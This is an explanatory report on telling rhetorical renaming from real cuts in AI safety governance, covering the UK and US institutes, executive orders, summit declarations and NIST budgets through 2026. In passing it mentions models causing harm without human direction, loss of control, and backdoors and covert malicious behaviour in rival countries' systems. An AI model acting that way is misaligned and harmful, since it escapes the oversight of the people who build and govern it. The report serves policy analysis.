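# Telling rhetorical reframing from substantive retreat in AI safety governance

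## What reframing and retreat mean

AI safety governance is the set of laws, public institutions, agreements and company promises that governments and companies use to try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They built much of it in late 2023 and 2024. Since early 2025, many of them have replaced "safety" in names and titles with "security", "standards", "innovation" or "action". People who follow the field disagree about how much this matters. Staff, testing and funding may stay the same after a renaming or be cut, and they can also be cut without one.

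*Reframing* is a change in the name, slogan or stated purpose of safety work that leaves its resources, powers and activities in place. *Substantive retreat* is a fall in the resources, access, duties or enforcement behind safety work, measured against a stated baseline and not made up elsewhere. The two are hard to tell apart mostly because honest observers with the same figures can pick different baselines, or look in different places for work that makes up the loss.

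### From Bletchley to the renamings

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration stating that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In the same week the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body whose technical staff would test such models. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Days earlier President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which among other things required developers of the largest models to report to the government. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks naming the risks they would consider intolerable and the steps they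 would take as a model approached them, but no authority could enforce these promises.

The wording then changed in a little over a year and a half:

- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The third summit in the series met in Paris as the AI Action Summit.
- **February 14, 2025:** The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
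- **June 2025:** The US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **February 2026:** The fourth summit met in New Delhi as the AI Impact Summit.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose title promises "innovation and security" where Biden's had promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI.
- **September 2026:** The US center changed its name again, and its abbreviation became CAISSI.

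Words and substance can each change or stay as they were, which gives four possible cases. All four have occurred.

| | Substance kept | Substance cut |
|---|---|---|
| **Words changed** | The British institute took a new name in February 2025 and went on testing frontier models and funding research on how to control them. | The 2023 US order, framed around safety, contained a reporting duty. The 2026 order, framed around security, relies on voluntary review. |
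| **Words kept** | The EU's AI Act kept its title, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, the date in the original text. | OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company then had. At the time it left unchanged the pledge on long-term safety in its charter, a public statement of principles from 2018. |

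These placements are open to dispute. OpenAI said it would spread the team's members across its other research groups. If all of the work and the promised computing power had gone with them, the case would belong in the left-hand column.

The US center is harder to place than any of the four. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported in July that the center had lost its director, Chris Fall. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. That looks like a case where the words changed and the substance was cut. But the center has been renamed twice, more than a year apart, and it may have stopped the work or only stopped showing the results to anyone outside the government.

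### How policies shrink

Political scientists encountered this problem in welfare and environmental policy long before AI. Their general term is dismantling, "the cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". *Dismantling public policy*, a 2012 volume of case studies by Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, describes several strategies that politicians use to dismantle policy. *Policy dismantling at EU level*, a 2019 article on environmental law by Gravey and Jordan, classifies these strategies by whether politicians actively decide to dismantle and whether they want the public to notice.

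Politicians who want credit for cuts use *active dismantling*, openly repealing or loosening rules. Those who want to cut but avoid blame can use *arena shifting*, which moves a whole policy to another level of government or another body, possibly with a different budget. *Dismantling by default* needs no decision. Protection falls because politicians leave a policy at its existing level while conditions change. The 2012 volume has a chapter on one example, the indexation of social benefits. A benefit fixed in cash buys less every year that prices rise, and no minister has to announce a cut. In *symbolic dismantling*, politicians loudly declare that they will cut but do not follow through.

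In symbolic dismantling, a government says it is doing less but carries on much as before, because the announcement itself pleases its intended audience. This deserves more attention in arguments about AI, where the usual suspicion is that a government talks about safety and does little. Typical symbolic acts listed in the literature include "relabeling policies", commissioning reports and holding consultations. Removing "safety" from an institute's name while leaving its laboratory alone fits the description closely.

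Gravey and Jordan had to distinguish symbolic dismantling from sincere attempts that failed, since both leave the law in place. They used documents and 17 interviews to trace attempts to dismantle EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016. In late 1992 the British government held the presidency of the EU Council and pressed for a list of laws to cut. It presented this as an application of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot act as well themselves. The European Commission, which alone could propose the repeals, responded with 20 items, all of them proposals for new laws rather than laws already in force. The British then drew up their own list of 37 existing directives and regulations, including one environmental directive to repeal and five to weaken.

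Gravey and Jordan place such episodes on a scale from symbolic to active. A government that commissions a report on red tape sits at the symbolic end. It moves toward the active end as other governments back the report, the item reaches the Council's agenda, and the Council endorses the recommendations. Gravey and Jordan conclude that the early attempts came to little because they were largely symbolic, and the later ones because their backers could not assemble a winning coalition. The same scale works for a renamed AI institute. An observer can watch for the steps that would follow if the new name were the start of a retreat, such as a smaller budget request, withdrawn guidance, or a repealed power.

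Gravey and Jordan also use the term "reframing", but they mean any new way of presenting dismantling to win support for it, as the British did with subsidiarity. Reframing in that sense is a tool of retreat. Reframing in the narrower sense defined above can turn into retreat later if the new language makes cuts easier to defend, so a verdict of "only a name" applies only to the date on which someone reaches it.

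Dismantling by default overlaps with the older idea of *drift*, meaning changes in the operation or effect of a policy that occur without significant changes in its structure. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used drift to challenge scholars who had concluded that the American welfare state was stable because Congress had repealed so little of it. The textbook case is a clause in a 1974 law on employee benefits that exempted from state regulation any health plan an employer financed directly. Hardly anyone noticed the clause. Companies then moved to such plans in large numbers, partly to escape the states' rules, and this weakened the states' power to deal with the growing number of uninsured people. After that, employers had only to block any revision of the clause, so a count of repeals would show no change.

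In AI governance, drift is the weakening of a policy that stays the same while the problem it addresses grows. A testing body with constant staff and powers drifts if developers release more models, or models that take longer to test. Hacker cautions that drift may be wholly inadvertent, and that one should not assume a policy ought to adjust by itself to every new risk. If somebody proposed an update and somebody else blocked it, that is much stronger evidence of deliberate retreat than the gap between policy and problem alone.

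Hacker sorts drift and three other kinds of policy change by how easily officials can redirect a policy from inside and how easily politicians can change it formally. Where both are hard, drift is likely. Where both are easy, politicians revise or repeal the policy. If officials can redirect a policy but legislators can't easily change it, the likely result is *conversion*, in which officials use an existing institution for new purposes. If the old policy resists redirection but new laws can pass, the likely result is *layering*, in which politicians add new institutions on top of the old.

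This gives rough predictions. The EU's AI Act sets out duties in detailed statutory text, and amending it requires the agreement of both Parliament and the member states, so drift is a danger there even if the law stays the same. The executive branch set up the US center and can reshape it, which makes conversion easy. Conversion also complicates a simple choice between reframing and retreat. A converted body may keep its entire budget and headcount while its staff stop one kind of work and start another, so its total spending does not reveal this change. Conversion is not reframing, because reframing requires that the activities stay in place. For the abandoned tasks, it counts as retreat unless someone else takes them up.

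### Declarations, practice and the number of rules

All of this concerns change over time, but a gap between what an organization says and what it does can also exist from the first day. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations adopt departments, programs and procedures because outsiders expect them, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures help with the work. When the procedures get in the way of the work, the organization keeps them but lets them have less effect on it. The resulting gap between what the organization formally declares and what it does is called *decoupling*.

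The paper explains how the gap between formal structure and practice survives. Organizations keep their goals vague, and data on results disappear or become hard to find. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial because a real inspection would expose the inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan note that outsiders often cooperate, as accrediting and government agencies tend to accept credentials and broad goals at face value. For AI companies, this suggests looking first at what outsiders can inspect. If a company has a detailed safety framework but allows no outside access, observers have little means of telling whether the framework guides practice or is decoupled from it. This does not mean the framework is a sham. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, and thought that the good faith the arrangement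 demands of staff may even bring out their best efforts.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes means-ends decoupling from the more familiar kind, in which practice doesn't follow policy. For example, a company might promise to test each model before release but skip some. In means-ends decoupling, the company does what it promised, but the practice has little bearing on the goal. It might run every test, but the tests could not detect the danger they are meant to find. An auditor who checks promises against conduct will catch the skipped tests, but it takes someone who understands the danger to recognize the useless ones.

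Conversely, a government or company may drop a public commitment but continue the practice, so that it can stop later without breaking a promise. The practice hasn't weakened yet, but it has lost a protection against being weakened later. Whether that counts as retreat depends on whether the commitment was itself a duty or only a statement of intent.

Laws and formal rules need their own measure. *Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2011) distinguishes *policy density*, which is how many things a government regulates and how many instruments it uses to do so, from *policy intensity*, which is how strict those instruments are and how many people, firms or activities they cover. The paper applies these measures to clean air policy in 24 developed democracies from 1976 to 2003, using a list of 20 targets (such as sulfur dioxide from coal plants and lead in gasoline)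 and 12 types of instrument. It counts each new target, new instrument, tightened standard or widening of coverage as one expansion, and each abolition or loosening as one dismantling. The net change is the number of expansions minus the number of dismantlings.

Density and intensity can move in opposite directions, particularly in a mature field. Knill and colleagues give the example of a country that must adopt new legislation under international law and compensates its companies by easing other burdens. The country ends up with more rules, but some of them are weaker. Executive Order 14409 is an example from AI policy. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service, lists nine tasks in the order, including a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws and a classified process for benchmarking models. This is a clear gain in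 density, since no comparable order was in force during the preceding year and a half. But companies take part in the review of new models voluntarily, so on this point the order is less intense than the 2023 reporting duty.

An acknowledged weakness of the method is that it counts events without weighing them, because a tax and an emission limit have no common unit. A trivial loosening therefore scores the same as a drastic one. *Regulation and its metrics three views of the cathedral* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) compares density and intensity with two rival approaches. One of these grades rules by their degree of obligation, their precision and how much they delegate to a third party. By that standard, a long voluntary framework scores poorly on obligation however many topics it covers.

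There is little reason to expect that AI safety policy can be reliably judged by its results, such as the number of serious incidents. Knill and colleagues tested this approach for clean air and could not consistently link policies to emission levels. Economic growth, industrial structure and time lags all complicate the link. AI incidents are rarer than emissions and much less well recorded.

### Choosing a baseline

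A *baseline* is the level against which an observer measures a change. It may be the past level, the promised level or the level the task now requires. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice.

Suppose a government testing institute received $100 million in 2024 and used it to test ten frontier models at $10 million each. Ministers promised it $140 million for 2027, but it receives $110 million that year. Prices have risen by 10 percent since 2024, so testing one model now costs $11 million. Developers release twenty frontier models in 2027, and testing them all would cost $220 million.

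| Baseline | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Past level, in cash | $110 million against $100 million | Growth of 10 percent |
| Past level, after inflation | $100 million against $100 million, in 2024 prices | Stagnation |
| Promised level | $110 million against $140 million | Retreat of 21 percent |
| Level the task needs | $110 million against $220 million | Retreat of 50 percent |

A minister can announce record funding for an institute on the same day that a critic says it has half of what it needs, and both can be telling the truth. They disagree about what the institute owes and to whom.

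The past level is the easiest to verify, but the choice of year can be manipulated. A start-up grant makes every later year look like a cut, and a year of delayed hiring makes every later year look like growth. The promised level suits questions of accountability, but a government that promised nothing can never fall short, while one that delivers most of a large promise appears to be in retreat. The level the task needs is closest to what people worried about AI care about, and it is the only baseline that captures drift, but it rests on the most contestable estimate. In the example, if automation had cut the cost of a test to $5.5 million, $110 million would cover all twenty models and the 50 percent retreat would vanish. When the number and ability of models grow quickly, a loose notion of need can make almost any budget look like a retreat. Anyone making such a claim should therefore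 state the workload and the cost per unit, so that others can dispute them.

### The transfer test

When a body has stopped performing a function, whichever baseline is used, another body may have taken it up. The *transfer test* is a check for such a successor before the function is counted as lost. The observer first defines the function without reference to the organization, for example as "testing new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks before release" rather than "the work of the US center". The observer then records who performed it at the baseline date and with what money, staff, legal powers and access to models. Next, the observer looks for a successor, which could be another agency, another level of government, a foreign institute or a private organization. Finally, the observer compares the successor's means with the original's and counts only the shortfall as retreat.

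The American case shows why the steps matter. Under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive access to major new models before and after their release. Executive Order 14409 then ordered a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework that would give the government 30 days to examine a new system before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency as the lead agency for this task and does not list NIST. NIST has a part in a separate framework under which companies disclose their models.

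Cyber testing has a successor, at least on paper. The order does not set up new testing for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so an observer would have to find out whether the NIST center still tests for them. Publication is a separate function from testing. If the results are classified, the public loses access to them even if the testing was transferred intact. That access was already limited, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency.

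Finding a successor does not rule out retreat, because a government can dismantle a policy by moving it to another body, which is called arena shifting. The new body may get the task without the money. The 2026 order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work. The new body may also have been doing similar work already, in which case treating it as a replacement counts the same activity twice. Staff in post and completed tests are better evidence that a transfer took place than an instruction to an agency, which is evidence only of intent.

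### Why names draw attention

Names dominate the discussion partly because they are easy to observe. A new name is public immediately and has an exact date, and journalists and researchers can compare names across countries without filing information requests. Checking baselines and transfers is slow, and the records are patchy. Budgets appear once a year and often combine safety work with other spending, few bodies publish staff lists, and testing agreements are largely confidential.

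A new name can signal a substantive change, since how officials describe an institution plausibly reflects what they think it is for. Carvao (2025), an opinion piece written a month after the first American renaming, described it as the mark of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competition. A name can also affect who applies for jobs at an institution and what its staff feel free to study. But when the piece was written, the American name was mostly a forecast of change. The British government had made a very similar change four months before the American renaming, and its institute's core work continued.

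The economics of signaling explains why a new name is weak evidence of retreat. Michael Spence's 1973 analysis of job markets showed that a signal distinguishes two types of sender only if it is harder for one of them to send. A degree informs an employer because less able applicants find it harder to earn. Renaming an institute is equally easy for a government that plans to gut it and for one that only wants to please a new audience.

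Bayes' rule can quantify how strongly a piece of evidence indicates retreat. The odds of retreat after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a retreat divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of retreating governments rename their safety bodies and 40 percent of other governments do. The ratio is 1.5, so an observer who began at even odds should move only to a 60 percent probability of retreat. Suppose also that 50 percent of retreating governments halve their testing budgets, compared with 5 percent of the others, which may have moved the work elsewhere. That ratio is 10, so the same observer should move to about 91 percent. A government can keep "safety" in a body's name as easily as remove it, so an unchanged name is equally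 weak evidence of commitment.

A government can signal commitment through actions that are hard to reverse. In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would write the US center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would constrain later administrations in a way that a name cannot, because abolishing the center would take another act of Congress. But the bill is still a long way from becoming law, and an authorization only permits spending, which Congress must then appropriate separately.

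## Names, mandates and summit wording

A body's *mandate* is the list of tasks and risks that a government has formally told it to work on. Governments often change a body's name and mandate in the same announcement, and news coverage focuses on the name. To see how the mandate changed, a reader can ignore the names and slogans in the old and new documents, compare the tasks, and mark each one as kept, added, dropped or reworded. For a reworded task, it helps to ask whether an official following the new wording would do anything differently.

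The text of a mandate can show that a government has stopped asking for a kind of work, but not how much of that work anyone was doing. Staff may never have carried out the old mandate, or may ignore the new one.

### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then added that Britain could have none of AI's economic benefits unless it mitigated the risks. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, includes his assurance that the institute's work "won't change".

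The rest of the release describes changes. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. The government said it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

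*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which the previous government published in November 2023, proposed to evaluate models for harm to society, such as biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Compared with that original plan, the 2025 announcement removed the task of evaluating models for bias.

Ministers disputed that description. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said its focus had been security from the start. The institute's first published test results, from May 2024, give this some support, since they covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards, but not bias. If the institute had planned to test for bias but had done little of it, then excluding bias mostly brought its stated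 plans into line with its work. Even so, critics could no longer hold the institute to the 2023 plan.

On the day of that statement, Kyle also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain where the excluded work would go. He said the department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. The transfer test applies to this claim. Neither program, as Kyle described it, tests frontier models for bias before release, so neither performs the function the 2023 plan gave the institute. The Challenge had also been running since 2023, so it did not replace anything the institute gave up in 2025.

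In the letter, Kyle told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. The press release does not mention the danger that an AI system might do harm without any human directing it to, which many safety researchers consider the central problem. All the dangers in the release involve people misusing AI for weapons, cyberattacks or crime, so someone who read only the release could have concluded that the government had dropped the subject. Kyle also reported that the institute had been instructed to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that does not appear in the release.

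The institute's later descriptions of itself are broader than its name. In 2026 the AI Security Institute said its mission was to equip governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough to cover everything in the 2023 plan. When it presented its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also described working with companies to improve the "safety and security" of their systems. Neither phrase reverses the exclusion of bias, but together they make it hard to argue that the institute has confined itself to crime and national defense.

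### The American renaming

The Trump administration at first considered a name that kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in 2025 that the new name was days away. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including its international role. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

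If the source was right, officials had settled on keeping most of the duties while "safety" was still in the name, so the later loss of the word was not by itself evidence of a plan to drop them. This evidence is thin because it rests on one person's account of an early draft. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the final duties. The table compares them with those the department described when it announced the institute in November 2023.

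| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing | Provide environments in which researchers can evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks |
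| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Foreign systems | Not listed | Assess rival countries' systems, including for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The center kept its work on testing and standards, so Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described it as still evaluating the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems, though with more attention to their commercial potential. But the word "safety" appears in none of the six tasks on the 2025 list. The list also omits the work on authenticating content and the reference to "known impacts", which was broad enough to include discrimination. The international task has almost reversed, since officials who once worked with foreign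 institutes to align their testing now also have to resist foreign rules.

Another phrase could affect daily work more than any of these. The center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A model that already helps people break into computers clearly qualifies, but a danger that researchers expect only from future systems might not. Because of the words "such as", a director could argue that the list permits or excludes work on loss of control, depending on whether they wanted to study it.

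Commentators drew conflicting conclusions from the announcement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, thought the change confirmed the administration's commitment to standards while moving the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A month later, Carvao took the harsher view that the new name marked a change in national priorities.

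As Carvao also noted, Lutnick's language is somewhat contradictory. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure to national security standards.

The optimistic reading fits the center's tasks better, and the pessimistic reading fits its statement of purpose. The tasks were probably the better guide to what staff would do in the following months. The purpose may matter more over several years, because managers can appeal to it when they have to choose between tasks.

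### The "super intelligence" order

The center got its third name in September 2026 because of a change in terminology across the federal government. On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's definition of "Super Intelligence", quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers the technologies that existing US law defines as artificial intelligence.

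This is close to a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor and leaves the others alone. In an ordinary renaming, ministers choose a word to go with a policy, so nobody can tell whether the word or the policy caused what happened next. The order changed only the word and kept the meaning the same, across the whole executive branch and on a known date.

The term's origin also makes a hidden plan for the center unlikely. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the term went from speech to policy in a week. Trump tried it at the United Nations General Assembly, then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

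The center's tasks hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the renamed body, lists the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the 2025 text twice named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner in standards work, while the newer text refers to "NIST staff". The order did not call for this edit, and NIST could have made it at any point in the intervening months. It might reflect a reorganization or mean nothing.

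The rest matches so closely that someone seems to have replaced only one term. The page still refers to the Department of Defense, for example, although Trump had earlier ordered it rebranded as the Department of War. The new name puts "innovation" ahead of "standards", and the "AI" in CAISSI now stands for "Advancing Innovation", but neither detail affects any task.

An order that changes the vocabulary of every agency would have renamed the center whether or not anybody wanted to weaken it. The September renaming alone is therefore almost no evidence about the center's future.

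Agencies adopted the new term quickly but unevenly. Within a day of the signing, NIST had retitled a topic page dating from 2017 *Super intelligence*, but the page still called NIST's voluntary guide to managing the technology's risks the AI Risk Management Framework. Giella found that the State Department called Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains, a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, reported from internal documents and recordings that senior NASA officials pressed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, and that some employees were worried. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

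Word counts in federal documents from this period can mislead researchers who use them to track policy. A search for "AI safety" could show a steep fall after September 2026 purely because the vocabulary changed.

The Risk Management Framework's content could also change while its title stays the same. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing them would change which harms the framework's users look for, but a comparison of titles would miss this.

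The order is a flawed test of whether renaming AI changes policy. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord alongside it. The administration also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force led by the director of national intelligence. If federal policy changes in 2027, nobody will be able to attribute the change to the new name alone.

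Legislation could still turn the new label into a new mandate. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, called the immediate change linguistic because statutes and existing contracts keep the old term. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), expects the proposal to affect several statutes, including those that authorize NIST's work on AI standards.

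If the definition that Congress receives repeats the present one, the laws will cover what they cover now. But in the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. If Congress replaced "AI" in the laws with that meaning, programs that now extend to hiring software and medical devices would cover only the most advanced systems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, already wants to reserve the term for models that have reached or come close to that level.

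Some critics object to the term "super intelligence" itself. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argued that the change affects more than the name, because "superintelligence" already referred to a prospect that some technologists hope will lead to abundance and others fear will lead to human extinction. This is a reasonable point about public expectations, but it does not identify any task that a federal body has stopped performing.

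### Retreat from which goal

Two people can agree on what every line of a mandate says and still disagree about whether it amounts to retreat. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers, of whom 20 study discrimination and 80 study catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. A minister narrows the mandate and moves the 20 to the misuse team. Total staff stays the same, but work on discrimination ends and the misuse team grows by 25 percent.

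For someone concerned with discrimination, excluding bias from the mandate is plainly a retreat. Biased systems can already affect decisions about jobs, loans and policing, and few other public bodies can examine frontier models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, objected to the exclusion in February 2025. Someone concerned with catastrophic misuse can answer that equality regulators, academics and journalists can study discrimination after release, while testing whether a model helps with weapons requires classified knowledge and has to happen before the model is public. On that view, the narrower mandate reserves scarce access for work that can't be done without it.

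The dispute is partly about values and partly about the factual question of whether outsiders can detect bias well enough without the institute's access. If they can, the loss is modest even for someone who cares mainly about discrimination. Otherwise, the government has given up work that nobody else can do.

Whether a change counts as a retreat has an answer once an observer names the goal. If a government has refocused, as it claims, the work it kept should gain roughly what the abandoned work lost. If the 20 researchers leave and nobody replaces them, the minister has cut the institute while claiming to refocus it. Checking this requires figures on money and staff, which mandates do not contain.

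People who worry about catastrophe also disagree among themselves, because the British and American texts cover different dangers.

| Danger | British documents, February 2025 | US task list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Named | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | Not named |
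| Models causing harm without human direction | Named in Kyle's letter | Not named as a general risk |
| Backdoors in rival countries' models | Not named | Named |

On paper, neither country retreated on misuse by terrorists or hackers. Kyle also made an explicit commitment on loss of control of AI, but the closest the American text comes is a task about "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, which does not cover a model built in California.

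### Summit texts

A summit declaration has no staff or laboratory, so readers have to judge its wording by the promises it contains. A useful promise specifies who will do what, by when, and who decides whether they have done it.

| Text | "Safety" in the title | Main undertaking | Deadline | Risk limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Only in the summit's title | Identify shared risks and continue a dialogue | Further meeting in 2024 | None |
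| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | Companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks | The next summit | Each company sets its own |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | Pursue shared priorities, such as wider access to AI | None | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | No | Cooperate voluntarily | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None | None in common |

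The Paris statement of February 2025, formally the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, kept the vocabulary of safety. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, and commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety. But they left out the warning of catastrophic harm that had made Bletchley unusual, and instead singled out the danger AI posed to the integrity of information. A word count would suggest continuity despite this omission.

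About sixty countries signed, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, giving different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States objected to the general direction of international regulation, whereas Britain wanted more on one class of serious risk, so it is a mistake to count the British refusal as a vote against safety. Britain's position also fits with the renaming in Munich three days later.

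An observer can also learn little from a signature. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, more than eighty countries endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI, with secure and trustworthy systems as one theme. This time the United States and the United Kingdom both signed. The declaration relied on voluntary cooperation and bound nobody to any specific safety measure, which made it easier to sign. The American signature is therefore weak evidence that Washington had moved closer to the other signatories on safety.

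The international network of safety institutes changed its name between these two summits. Ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name is a quite accurate description of the technical part of the work, which is developing common ways to test models. By then neither the British nor the American member had "safety" in its name, so the old name no longer described them. An observer who has already counted those two renamings as signs of retreat should not count the network's renaming as a third, independent sign.

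The word "safety" came back on November 9, 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

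The Paris Call improves on the Paris and New Delhi summit texts because it describes particular acts by particular companies. It compares less favorably with the Seoul commitments, in which companies including Google and Meta accepted a deadline and agreed to set their own risk limits. The Paris Call puts more emphasis on warning others about incidents, which could be valuable if companies do it promptly. But it has fewer company signatories and no date by which any of them must act, and the words "where appropriate" allow a company to decide that a particular model needs no outside test.

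## Budgets

Promising to test AI models costs a government nothing until it has to pay the testers, so funding is better evidence of its intentions than wording. But the budget figures in news stories come from different stages of the budget process, and the figure at one stage can differ greatly from the figure at the next.

### From request to spending

The US federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The president first sends Congress a *request* that proposes funding for each agency. Congress may also pass an *authorization*, a law that permits a program and often names a sum for it but provides no money. The money comes from an *appropriation*, a separate law that lets the agency commit funds. The agency then spends by hiring people and signing contracts.

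After the president signs an appropriation into law, NIST needs an approved spend plan before it receives the funds. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) explains that NIST drafts the plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress then approves it. The March 2026 *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal) showed that year's plan still under review in the executive branch in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

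A proposed cut shows only what the president wants. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $831.9 million for all of NIST. NIST (2025) described this as a decrease of about $628 million, while MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported a requested cut of $325 million. Both figures are correct. The larger one matches a comparison with the 2024 budget, which included about $303 million of earmarks, money that individual members of Congress direct to outside projects. The 2025 budget had no earmarks. The request was therefore a cut of 43 percent from the 2024 budget or 28 percent from the 2025 budget.

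Congress rejected most of it. The table uses Gates and Szakal's figures, in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
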